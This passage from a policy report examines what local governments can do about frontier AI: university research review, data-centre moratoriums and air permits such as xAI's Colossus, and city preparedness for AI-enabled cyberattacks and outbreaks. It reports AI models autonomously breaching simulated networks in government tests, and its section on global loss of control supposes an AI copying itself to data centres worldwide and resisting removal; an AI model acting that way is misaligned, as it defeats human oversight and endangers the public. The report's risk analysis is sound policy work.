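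Local pressure has so far changed some details of the project, but not the centre's purpose or its partner. The university is considering treated wastewater for cooling in response to residents' concerns. It also spent months re-examining Willow Run because township leaders asked it to, but eventually rejected the site because of contamination, property problems and a lack of local government support. The township's switch to total opposition may therefore have weakened the case for the site it once preferred.

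### What universities control in AI

Universities train few of the most capable models. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. The Michigan centre gives a rough idea of what a well-funded university could do. Fifty megawatts could run about 35,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were commonly used for training in 2024. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take just under three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in state frontier AI laws. If the academic building got power in proportion to its floor space, its chips would need about 16 months. The centre is due to open in 2030, when models trained with that much computation will probably be common.

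Universities contribute to frontier AI mainly through the people and ideas they supply. Frontier developers recruit their graduates and professors and use methods that academics publish. For example, direct preference optimisation, a widely used way to train chatbots on human judgements, came from Stanford in 2023. Universities also study how models fail, so a broad local ban on advanced AI research could stop safety work while companies elsewhere carried on. A council would do better to ask about particular decisions the university makes.

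| What the university controls | What a council could request | What would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: appointments, leave and outside work | A public register of professors' paid work for frontier developers | The register reveals work that the university did not previously disclose |
| Partnerships: research contracts and gifts | Safety conditions in agreements with AI developers | A signed contract includes them, or the university turns down a partner that refuses |
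| Computing centres: who uses them and for what | A review before any very large training run | Records show that the centre changed, delayed or refused a run |
| Research review: which experiments need approval | A committee for hazardous AI experiments, with a resident as a member | Minutes show that the committee altered or stopped a project |

The last column would show that the university had changed, but not that the council was the reason. In 2020 Stanford began asking researchers who wanted grants from its AI institute to explain how they would reduce the social risks of their projects, though no city had required it. A council could more credibly claim credit if the university's records cited its request and similar universities elsewhere had not made the same change. Cambridge easily passes that test, because David Baltimore could name experiments that were legal in the next city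 but not in his own. As of early December 2026, no council is known to have achieved anything similar for AI.

Bloomington would need Indiana University's agreement, since the university is a state institution. The easiest change to ask for is probably a seat for a resident on a research review committee. The university could grant this without conceding that the city has any authority over its research.

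## Can control of land, power and permits slow frontier AI?

Most frontier AI runs in buildings that private companies own or rent, and those companies usually need local permission to build. A township can't apply its zoning to a state university, as Ypsilanti found, but local governments have used their permitting power over private companies to delay some data centres and stop others. So far they have hardly slowed construction nationwide, and they have rarely given frontier AI risk as a reason.

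### Zoning and moratoriums

Zoning rules determine what owners may build on their land. If the rules don't allow a data centre, the developer has to ask the council to change them, and the council can refuse. City councils in Arizona have unanimously rejected major AI data centres, according to *Siting and Land Use* (Morton, 2026). A refusal doesn't always end a project. In August 2025, Tucson's council refused to annex the site of a data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and continued with the same site under the county's rules.

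A moratorium temporarily stops a whole category of projects. The council tells its staff not to accept or approve applications until it has studied the effects and written permanent rules. Most moratoriums last 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026).

In May 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Illinois (not the city that tried to ban superintelligence) adopted a typical moratorium, voting unanimously and with little debate to pause data centres larger than 5 megawatts for six months. The council required at least two public hearings during the pause and could extend it, according to WGLT's *Bloomington approves 6-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). One councilmember wanted to start immediately on rules like those Aurora and McLean County already had.

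Minneapolis shows how a pause can expire before the rules are ready. Its council approved a pause on June 25, 2026, and voted 7–6 for permanent rules on November 12. A late amendment required the council to approve every new data centre individually, which was the second choice of members who wanted a complete ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He was willing to sign the city staff's draft, which he called one of the strictest in the country, but he thought case-by-case votes would be arbitrary and amount to "a de facto ban".

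The council failed to override the veto on November 20, and the moratorium expired the next day. MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of the next vote. The council and the mayor agreed that the city needed strict rules, but the moratorium ended almost four weeks before the council could vote on new ones.

### Water, electricity and tax breaks

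Data centres need water for cooling, and a city that supplies it can set limits. San Angelo, Texas, has rules on water use and cooling, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* (2026). Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so it has an interest in such rules, but it also says councils still reject projects that promise to recycle their cooling water. A local utility can go further and refuse service, as Ypsilanti's did.

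Cities have less control over electricity. A city-owned utility can negotiate terms with a large customer, but a private one answers mainly to state regulators. Even Memphis, which owns its utility, needed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to approve 150 megawatts for a frontier developer's data centre in 2024. Federal regulators are also becoming more involved. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change how they connect customers that need more than 50 megawatts, according to FXStreet (2026).

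Tax breaks are easier for a city to withhold, because it only has to decline to offer one. Some cities also create a special tax district, where the city pays for roads and pipes to the site and recovers the cost from the extra property tax the project brings in. Voters have begun to demand a say in these deals. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* lists ballot measures in the Wisconsin cities of Port Washington, which has an OpenAI and Oracle site, and Janesville, where the measure covered developments worth more than $450 million.

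But withholding the tax break probably wouldn't stop a company from building, though it would save the city money. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would earn at least $3 billion a year, and a yearly tax break of $30 million would be worth 1% of that.

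### Air permits for Colossus

A company that can't get enough electricity from the grid may generate its own, but it then needs an air pollution permit. This requirement gave a county health department authority over xAI, one of the few companies that build frontier models. xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, trains its Grok models at two data centres in Memphis called Colossus and Colossus 2.

Colossus opened in June 2024 and ran on as many as 35 gas turbines that had no permits, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), a press release from opponents of the project. The operation relied on a rule that allowed temporary turbines for up to 364 days. On July 2, 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Its conditions were detailed:

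- xAI had to install the best available pollution controls by September 1, according to Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.
- The turbines could generate up to 247 megawatts, with limits on several pollutants and on how often they started up, according to Particle News.
- The company had to report twice a year and keep five years of monitoring records.
- The permit would expire on January 2, 2027.

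Civil-rights and environmental groups appealed, but in December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to uphold the permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. The company said that by then it had removed all the temporary turbines. The permit probably made the air cleaner than it would have been with 35 uncontrolled turbines, but it did not delay the computers, which had been running for a year.

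The county had even less influence over Colossus 2. That data centre is in Memphis, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where Shelby County's permits don't apply. Mississippi's regulators decided that portable turbines could run there for up to a year without air permits. They later issued a permit for 41 turbines, and the NAACP, a civil-rights group, has appealed it. Gaffney reports that by July 2026 the site had 69 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

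The NAACP had already sued in April over the unpermitted turbines. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. A county that tried to shut down a frontier training site could expect the Justice Department to oppose it too.

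Memphis's city council acted only after both data centres were running. In October 2026 it split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then voted 7–5 for a 135-day pause.

### How much have local refusals stopped?

Moratoriums have spread faster than Berkeley's gas ban did. Local governments passed 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). That is a little over 1% of the country's general-purpose local governments.

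Other counts are lower. The investor newsletter Interconnected listed 183 active moratoriums in August, and the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 300 in October. The highest count probably includes expired moratoriums, and no tracker covers every small town.

The two best-known estimates of the effect on construction give very different impressions:

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
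|---|---|---|
| Result | Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 | Moratoriums are likely to delay three projects, about 2.3 gigawatts out of 21 in the areas they cover |
| Method | Catalogues projects that met local opposition and adds up their value | Checks each project against permits, property records and satellite images |
| Interest | Sells reports on political risk to data centres | Sells forecasts of data-centre construction |

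The first result comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and the second from Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Data Center Watch has a commercial reason to find a lot of risk. SemiAnalysis's customers want accurate forecasts, though many also profit from the data center boom.

The results don't necessarily conflict. Data Center Watch includes zoning refusals and lawsuits as well as moratoriums, and it counts a project's full value even if the delay is short. Its $68 billion total is also hard to convert into computing power. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion with its chips. If the total includes chips, it would pay for little more than one gigawatt.

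SemiAnalysis found that most moratoriums miss the projects they might have delayed, because a project is just outside the boundary, already has its permit, or won't need one until the pause is over. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" in November 2026, when it had no applications for any. Such a pause delays nothing at first, though it may lead developers to look elsewhere.

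Opposition is only one cause of delay. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), before most of the moratoriums passed.

The effect could grow. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was under construction by November 2026, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. SemiAnalysis expects another 62 gigawatts in 2028, most of which is not yet under construction. It considers a permit freeze by the state of Texas the biggest threat to those plans, ahead of anything a city has done.

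### Bills, water and noise

Few people who publicly oppose data centres mention catastrophic risk. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists the common objections as utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, November 2026) describes recent action in Boise, Memphis, Edmond in Oklahoma and Marshalltown in Iowa. The reasons it reports for the cities' actions include traffic, vibration and stormwater, and none concern what AI models might do.

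The official record may understate people's fears about AI. A moratorium is easier to defend in court if it rests on land use, so even a council that worried about superintelligence would have good reason to cite water as its reason for acting. Residents of Minneapolis suburbs told Axios that the future of AI was one of their concerns. But nobody seems to have counted how often people raise it at hearings, and it is clearly not the main complaint.

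The motive for the opposition determines what would end it. A developer can offer to pay for new power lines, recycle its water and build a sound wall. In November 2026 the Senate approved a bill to speed up permitting reviews and make data centres pay for energy costs, MPR News reported. A law like that could satisfy many residents and let companies build frontier data centres faster.

### How states have responded

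State legislators haven't yet moved against data-centre moratoriums as they did against gas bans, but some states have made it hard for localities to refuse data centres. Under Texas law, the procedure for a city moratorium takes about three months, according to TradesmenUp, a trade newsletter. Hood County, also in Texas, dropped a ban after a state senator threatened legal action, according to a report reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026).

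A company can also use state law to challenge a local refusal. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle now plan to use. The developer sued, arguing that state law does not let a community exclude a legitimate land use entirely. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project in return for payments that included money for local fire departments.

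Other states have moved in the opposite direction. New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause in March 2026 that would last until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which thought the bill unlikely to advance.

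This is better evidence for the persuasion view than anything on superintelligence bans. Hundreds of localities acted, one large state followed and national politicians took up the issue. By November 4, voters had favoured tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026. But the demand that spread was for cheaper electricity and quieter neighbourhoods, which a state could provide without making any model safer.

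### One data centre against the national total

The effect of a local refusal on national computing power depends on three things:

computing lost = capacity delayed × length of delay × share not rebuilt elsewhere

Take a 300-megawatt data centre proposed in Lysander, New York, where the town responded with a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). Suppose the moratorium delays it by a year. If no other site makes up for it, the country loses 0.3 gigawatt-years of computing. (A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt running for a year.)

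Gaffney reports that data centres use 4% to 5% of American electricity, which works out at about 22 gigawatts on average. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027, which would bring the national total to roughly 60, though this figure is imprecise because it adds average use to new capacity. The table also shows the three projects that SemiAnalysis thinks moratoriums will delay, again assuming each delay lasts a year.

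| Share not rebuilt elsewhere | Lysander, gigawatt-years lost | Share of US total | Three delayed projects, gigawatt-years lost | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.25% | 1.15 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.05% | 0.23 | 0.4% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

American developers add 38 gigawatts a year, enough to replace the capacity of Lysander's project in about three days and that of all three projects in about three weeks. Those times are upper limits, since they assume that none of the projects moves elsewhere.

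Nobody has measured the last term well. AI Now Institute, which supports local bans, accepts that some developers respond by targeting neighbouring districts. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones. That pattern fits displacement, but rural land is also cheaper, so companies might have gone there anyway. A single approval can also add more capacity than many refusals block. *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* (CommercialSearch) reports that Utah's 9-gigawatt Stratos project won approval despite local opposition. That project is about four times as large as the three delayed projects together.

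There are also reasons to think the share isn't zero. Electricity is scarce, and a developer that loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. Vacancy in existing data centres is at a record low, so there is little space to rent in the meantime. If chips were scarcer than electricity, the developer would install them at its next site, and the refusal would delay it much less.

The calculation treats all computing power as equal, but most data centres don't train frontier models. If a county stopped Colossus 2, the national total would fall by only a few per cent, but one of four leading American developers would lose its main training site. The other three would carry on, and might hire its researchers.

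### Does a delay reduce the risk?

People who want to slow AI down argue that any delay gives researchers more time to make models safe and legislators more time to act. On this view, even a three-week delay helps, and thousands of local refusals could add up to months. This is possible in principle. If local and state governments held up a quarter of the capacity planned for 2028 for a year, and developers built half of it elsewhere, the loss would be almost 8 gigawatt-years.

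The main counterargument is that computing will move to places with weaker oversight. Within the United States, such moves are a bigger problem for air and water than for frontier AI risk. California's SB 53 applies no matter where a developer's computers are, so a company that moves a data centre from Minnesota to Mississippi still has to publish its safety plan. But residents of Southaven, Mississippi, live beside a power plant that serves a data centre in another state.

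A move abroad would be more worrying, because a foreign government could have more access to the hardware than an American county would, and American police and courts would have less. OpenAI is already involved in a very large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. But land disputes in a few hundred towns are unlikely to be the main reason a company builds overseas, given how much it can still build in Texas or Utah.

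Refusals can also change which companies fall behind. xAI ran turbines before it got a permit, while a more cautious company might have waited. If local rules are strict but enforcement is slow, the companies most willing to ignore the rules gain time on the others. This is troubling for frontier AI risk because those companies could treat safety testing the same way.

### Could a permit require safety measures?

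A county could approve a data centre on conditions that address frontier AI risk, instead of refusing it. No local government is known to have done this. The Colossus air permit is a useful model for the form of such conditions, because it sets numerical limits, requires regular reports and stored records, and has an expiry date. An air regulator couldn't simply add AI conditions to such a permit, because it has authority over pollution, not over what a computer calculates.

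Zoning approvals are more flexible, but their conditions generally have to concern the building's effects. The table lists some possible conditions, starting with the easiest to defend.

| Condition | Link to the building | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested way to cut all power, including on-site generators | Strong; firefighters need it | The fire department, through drills | A dangerous model may have copies elsewhere |
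| Guards, locked server halls and an outside security audit | Strong | Police or a hired auditor | Thieves can also steal a model over the internet |
| A report to the county within 24 hours of a break-in, fire or cyberattack on the site | Fairly strong | County emergency staff | The company decides what to report |
| A report of any loss of control during training | Weak | Nobody local | State law may override it, as in California |
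| An outside safety test before a large training run | Very weak | Nobody local | A court would probably see it as a rule about AI, not land |

The first three conditions could make a frontier model harder to steal and help a fire crew respond to an emergency, but they would not make the model behave better.

A permit condition may also fail to bind the AI developer, because specialist builders often own the data centre and rent it to the developer. The county could ask the developer to sign as well, which is easier in a negotiated agreement than in an ordinary permit. Tax breaks help because a company that wants one has to accept the city's contract. Case-by-case approval would also create a chance to negotiate, although Frey vetoed that process in Minneapolis.

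The cost of delay gives the county some leverage in such a negotiation. Cleanview estimates that a month's delay would cost a 300-megawatt data centre at least $250 million in revenue. A developer in a hurry should be willing to pay $1 million for a security audit to avoid that delay. It would be much less willing to let a county halt a training run, and if the county insisted, the developer would have good reason to look for another site.

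## Can a city protect itself against attacks that use AI?

A city can prepare for what people might do with a frontier model, even though it can't make the model safer by adding conditions to a building permit. Local governments run many of the services that an attacker might target, including water systems, 911 centres, some hospitals and most elections. Preparation can limit the damage from a cyberattack or an outbreak, although a small city may struggle to justify the cost.

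### What current models can do to a network

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. The newer model's median cost was $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

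The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the newer model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But many small cities have no security team either. Safeguards also give limited protection once open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reach similar abilities. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and later tests found a smaller gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that open models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in ability.

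Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not clearly increased by September 2026. Martin also reports that models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. This is mildly encouraging for cities because they already know how to fix such weaknesses.

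### How cities recovered from ransomware

Ransomware attackers lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. State and local governments are more likely to face such an attack than almost any other major emergency, according to Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026). Nobody has publicly linked the attacks in the table to a frontier model, but they are a useful guide because an AI attacker would also have to get in, spread through the network and lock or steal something.

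| City | Known cost | Recovery | What helped or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | At least $2.6 million | Months for some services | Lost years of police video |
| Baltimore, 2019 | About $18 million, including lost or delayed revenue | Months for some services | Some data had no backup |
| St. Paul, Minnesota, 2025 | $2.5 million for the immediate response | 75% of systems after three months | Offline backups and outside help |
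| Fort Scott, Kansas, 2026 | Unknown | Complete by August 23 | Emergency and industrial systems were separate |
| Lancaster, Ohio, 2026 | Unknown | Incomplete after 22 days | The attack did not directly affect 911 or water |
| Suisun City, California, 2026 | Unknown | Incomplete after about three months | Emergency dispatchers had to move |

The ransom demands were much smaller than the recovery costs. Atlanta's was roughly $50,000, according to Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government*, and Baltimore's was about $76,000. The recovery costs are hard to compare because the cities counted different things. St. Paul's total leaves out later security improvements, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026).

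The attack on St. Paul shows why cities need backups. On July 25, 2025, city staff found that attackers had taken over privileged accounts on a backup server. If that server had held the only copies, the attackers could have destroyed them. But the city also kept "air-gapped" backups, which have no connection to the network, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025). Staff confirmed they had clean copies from the day of detection, shut down the whole network three days later and refused to pay a ransom. In Baltimore, by contrast, some employees had kept files only on their own computers.

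Recovery was slow even with the backups. A quarter of St. Paul's systems were still down on October 22, though the city had called the recovery "swift" in August, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). Staff had to test each system before reconnecting it, and more than 3,000 employees had to reset their passwords in person. Backups also can't undo a theft, and the attackers took sensitive information on 12,484 people, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul data breach*.

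Separating networks can prevent an attack on office computers from reaching the water plant. Fort Scott shut down City Hall and its core network, but its public safety and industrial control systems were isolated (Topping, 2026, *Fort Scott restores systems after ransomware attack*). In Lancaster, residents mainly faced delays in paying by card (Topping, 2026, *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*). The disruption was worse in Suisun City, where dispatchers had to relocate and public counters closed for weeks (Focal News, 2026, *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies*). It isn't clear how much of the difference was due to network design and how much to luck.

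When systems fail, staff can sometimes work by hand. Police in St. Paul managed without the computers in their cars, according to the Star Tribune's *St. Paul employee data could be at risk in cyberattack*, and departments used manual processes to get the payroll out on time. In 2023 hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water authority kept supplying customers by running the station manually. In elections, officials can recount paper ballots if the counting machines fail. But working by hand requires employees who have practised, and a utility that automates its pumps may gradually lose the people who know how to run them by hand.

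Outside help matters too. The Minnesota National Guard spent 17 days in St. Paul and helped install security software on thousands of devices. In August 2019 an attack hit more than 20 Texas local governments at once, many of them through a shared computer contractor. State teams helped, and more than half of the governments were operating normally within about three weeks. AI could make simultaneous attacks much more common, because attackers would need fewer skilled people for each target. A state with enough staff to help 20 cities at once might not have enough to help 200.

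These cases suggest which measures work, but they don't show how many days of recovery time each one saves. Cities with good backups probably also have better staff and more money, so some of them would have recovered faster even without the backups.

### The end of free federal help

Small governments used to get much of their cyber defence from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs. For more than 20 years it shared warnings between states and offered free or heavily discounted monitoring. The Trump administration announced a $10 million cut in March 2025, and federal funding ended that September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The government said the centre duplicated other federal programmes, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC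 Membership Under New Model*. The government had already stopped funding a sister centre for election offices.

MS-ISAC now charges for membership. Eight months after the funding ended, it had lost dozens of states and more than 10,000 local jurisdictions that could not afford it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together* is more positive, reporting more than 5,000 paying organisations and over 25,000 local bodies eligible through statewide memberships. However, eligible bodies may not use the service, and statewide memberships can lapse. Texas bought membership for more than 6,000 public bodies, but only through November 2026.

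The centre says the cuts have had minimal effect on the quality of its threat intelligence. It has an interest in saying so, and the quality matters little to towns that no longer receive the intelligence. Warnings also may not prevent an attack. The federal cybersecurity agency published an alert about the Interlock ransomware group on July 22, 2025, three days before St. Paul discovered it had been attacked. Interlock later took credit for the attack.

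In 2021, Congress also created a four-year, $1 billion grant programme for state and local cybersecurity. The rules for the final year barred states from spending the money on MS-ISAC.

### Looking for a new disease in sewage

If someone designed a pathogen with an AI model's help, a city would need to notice the outbreak early and then treat or protect many people quickly, because it can't shut down its residents as it can an infected computer network.

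Wastewater monitoring helps with the first task. People infected with some viruses shed genetic material in their stool, often before they feel ill. Staff at a treatment plant collect samples, a laboratory measures the amount of a particular genetic sequence in each, and analysts compare the results with those from earlier samples. One sample can cover a whole city, including people who never see a doctor.

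In *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (2020), Jordan Peccia and colleagues evaluated the method in New Haven, Connecticut. They tested sewage sludge daily during the first wave of Covid-19, at a plant serving about 200,000 people. Virus levels in the sludge rose and fell 1 to 4 days ahead of hospital admissions and 6 to 8 days ahead of reported positive tests. But the lead over positive tests shrank to 0 to 2 days when the researchers dated each test by when the patient gave the sample, so most of that lead came from slow reporting of the clinical tests.

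Even a short lead can be valuable. If infections double every three days, a city that acts six days earlier faces a quarter as many cases as it otherwise would. With a two-day lead, it faces about 63% as many. Both figures assume that officials act as soon as they get the result, but they may not if they worry about a false alarm.

Standard wastewater tests find only the pathogens the laboratory looks for, so they could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar virus, but it costs more, and the virus might make up a tiny fraction of the material until many people were infected. Wastewater testing would also give little warning of an anthrax release, because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. About a fifth of American homes use septic tanks or similar systems, which sampling at a treatment plant doesn't cover.

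A surge plan covers the second task, listing the buildings, staff and supplies that a city would use to treat far more patients than usual or hand out medicine. Since 2004 a federal programme has asked large metropolitan areas to plan for getting antibiotics to everyone within 48 hours of an anthrax attack. At that pace, a town of 20,000 would have to serve about 420 people an hour, day and night, or about 170 if one person collected medicine for each household. A school gymnasium could probably handle that. If no drug or vaccine existed, the plan would only help the town find extra beds, distribute masks and support people who stayed at home.

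Hospitals also need surge plans for cyberattacks. When ransomware hit Scripps Health in San Diego in 2021, ambulances took patients elsewhere. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) found that ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by about 35%.

### What to add to an emergency plan

Most cities already have an emergency plan for floods, fires and power cuts. A separate plan for AI would repeat much of it, but a few additions would be useful:

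- Plan for an attack that hits neighbouring cities, the county and a shared contractor on the same day, so that the usual helpers are busy.
- Require staff to confirm unusual orders by calling back on a known number, because scammers can imitate a mayor's voice.
- Add to the city's inventory of AI systems who may switch each one off and how staff would carry on without it. Contract terms can require the supplier to help.
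- Choose someone to handle the urgent warnings that California's law requires from AI developers, because a police dispatcher who took the call would need to know whom to tell.

A city could test all of this in a half-day exercise.

### Why preparation can't contain a global loss of control

Preparation works best against an attack that affects a limited number of places and eventually ends. St. Paul, for example, removed its attackers with help from the state, the FBI, the National Guard and a private security firm, all of which still had working computers.

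A global loss of control could leave a city without that help. If an AI system had copied itself to data centres around the world and was resisting removal, a city that restored its backups might be attacked again as soon as it reconnected. Workers could run the pumps by hand until they ran out of fuel or treatment chemicals, which could save lives for days or weeks but would not bring the AI system back under human control. A very severe pandemic is an intermediate case, because a city could slow the spread but would depend on others for a vaccine.

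### What a small city can afford

Supporters of preparation argue that it is worth doing whether cities should rely on their own powers or on persuading higher levels of government. It protects residents directly, and officials who have run a drill can tell Congress exactly what they can't handle. Even a sceptic who expects nothing from local AI policy should want a city to be able to restore its records after a fire. But these benefits still have to be worth the money.

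St. Paul's mayor proposed spending more than $1 million on cybersecurity in 2026, according to MeriTalk SLG. At the same rate per resident, a town of 20,000 would spend about $67,000 a year. An attack as expensive per resident as Baltimore's would cost that town about $600,000. If the spending prevented two-thirds of that loss, or $400,000, which is a generous assumption, it would pay for itself only if the town expected such an attack at least once every six years, a yearly chance of about 17%.

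Known attacks seem to be rarer than that. Focal News reports that cyberattacks have hit at least 60 public institutions in the San Francisco Bay Area since 2019. Even if all of those were among the region's 110 cities and counties, the rate would be only about 7% a year. Some attacks never become public, and AI may make attacks more frequent. Even so, a council that judged the package by money alone could reasonably turn it down and put the $67,000 toward hiring a firefighter, which might cover most of the cost.

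The case is much stronger for the cheapest measures. If keeping offline backups and testing them yearly costs the town $10,000 a year and would save $200,000 in an attack, it is worth doing if the yearly risk of an attack is at least 5%. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, printing paper forms and practising with manual pumps mostly take staff time. The town can share a security specialist with the county and leave laboratory work on wastewater to the state.

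The calculation also leaves out the risk to lives, which depends on which service fails. Residents can manage for three weeks without paying water bills by card, but some could die if emergency dispatch were down that long. A town that can afford to protect only one system properly should therefore choose emergency dispatch, or the water plant if the county already runs dispatch.
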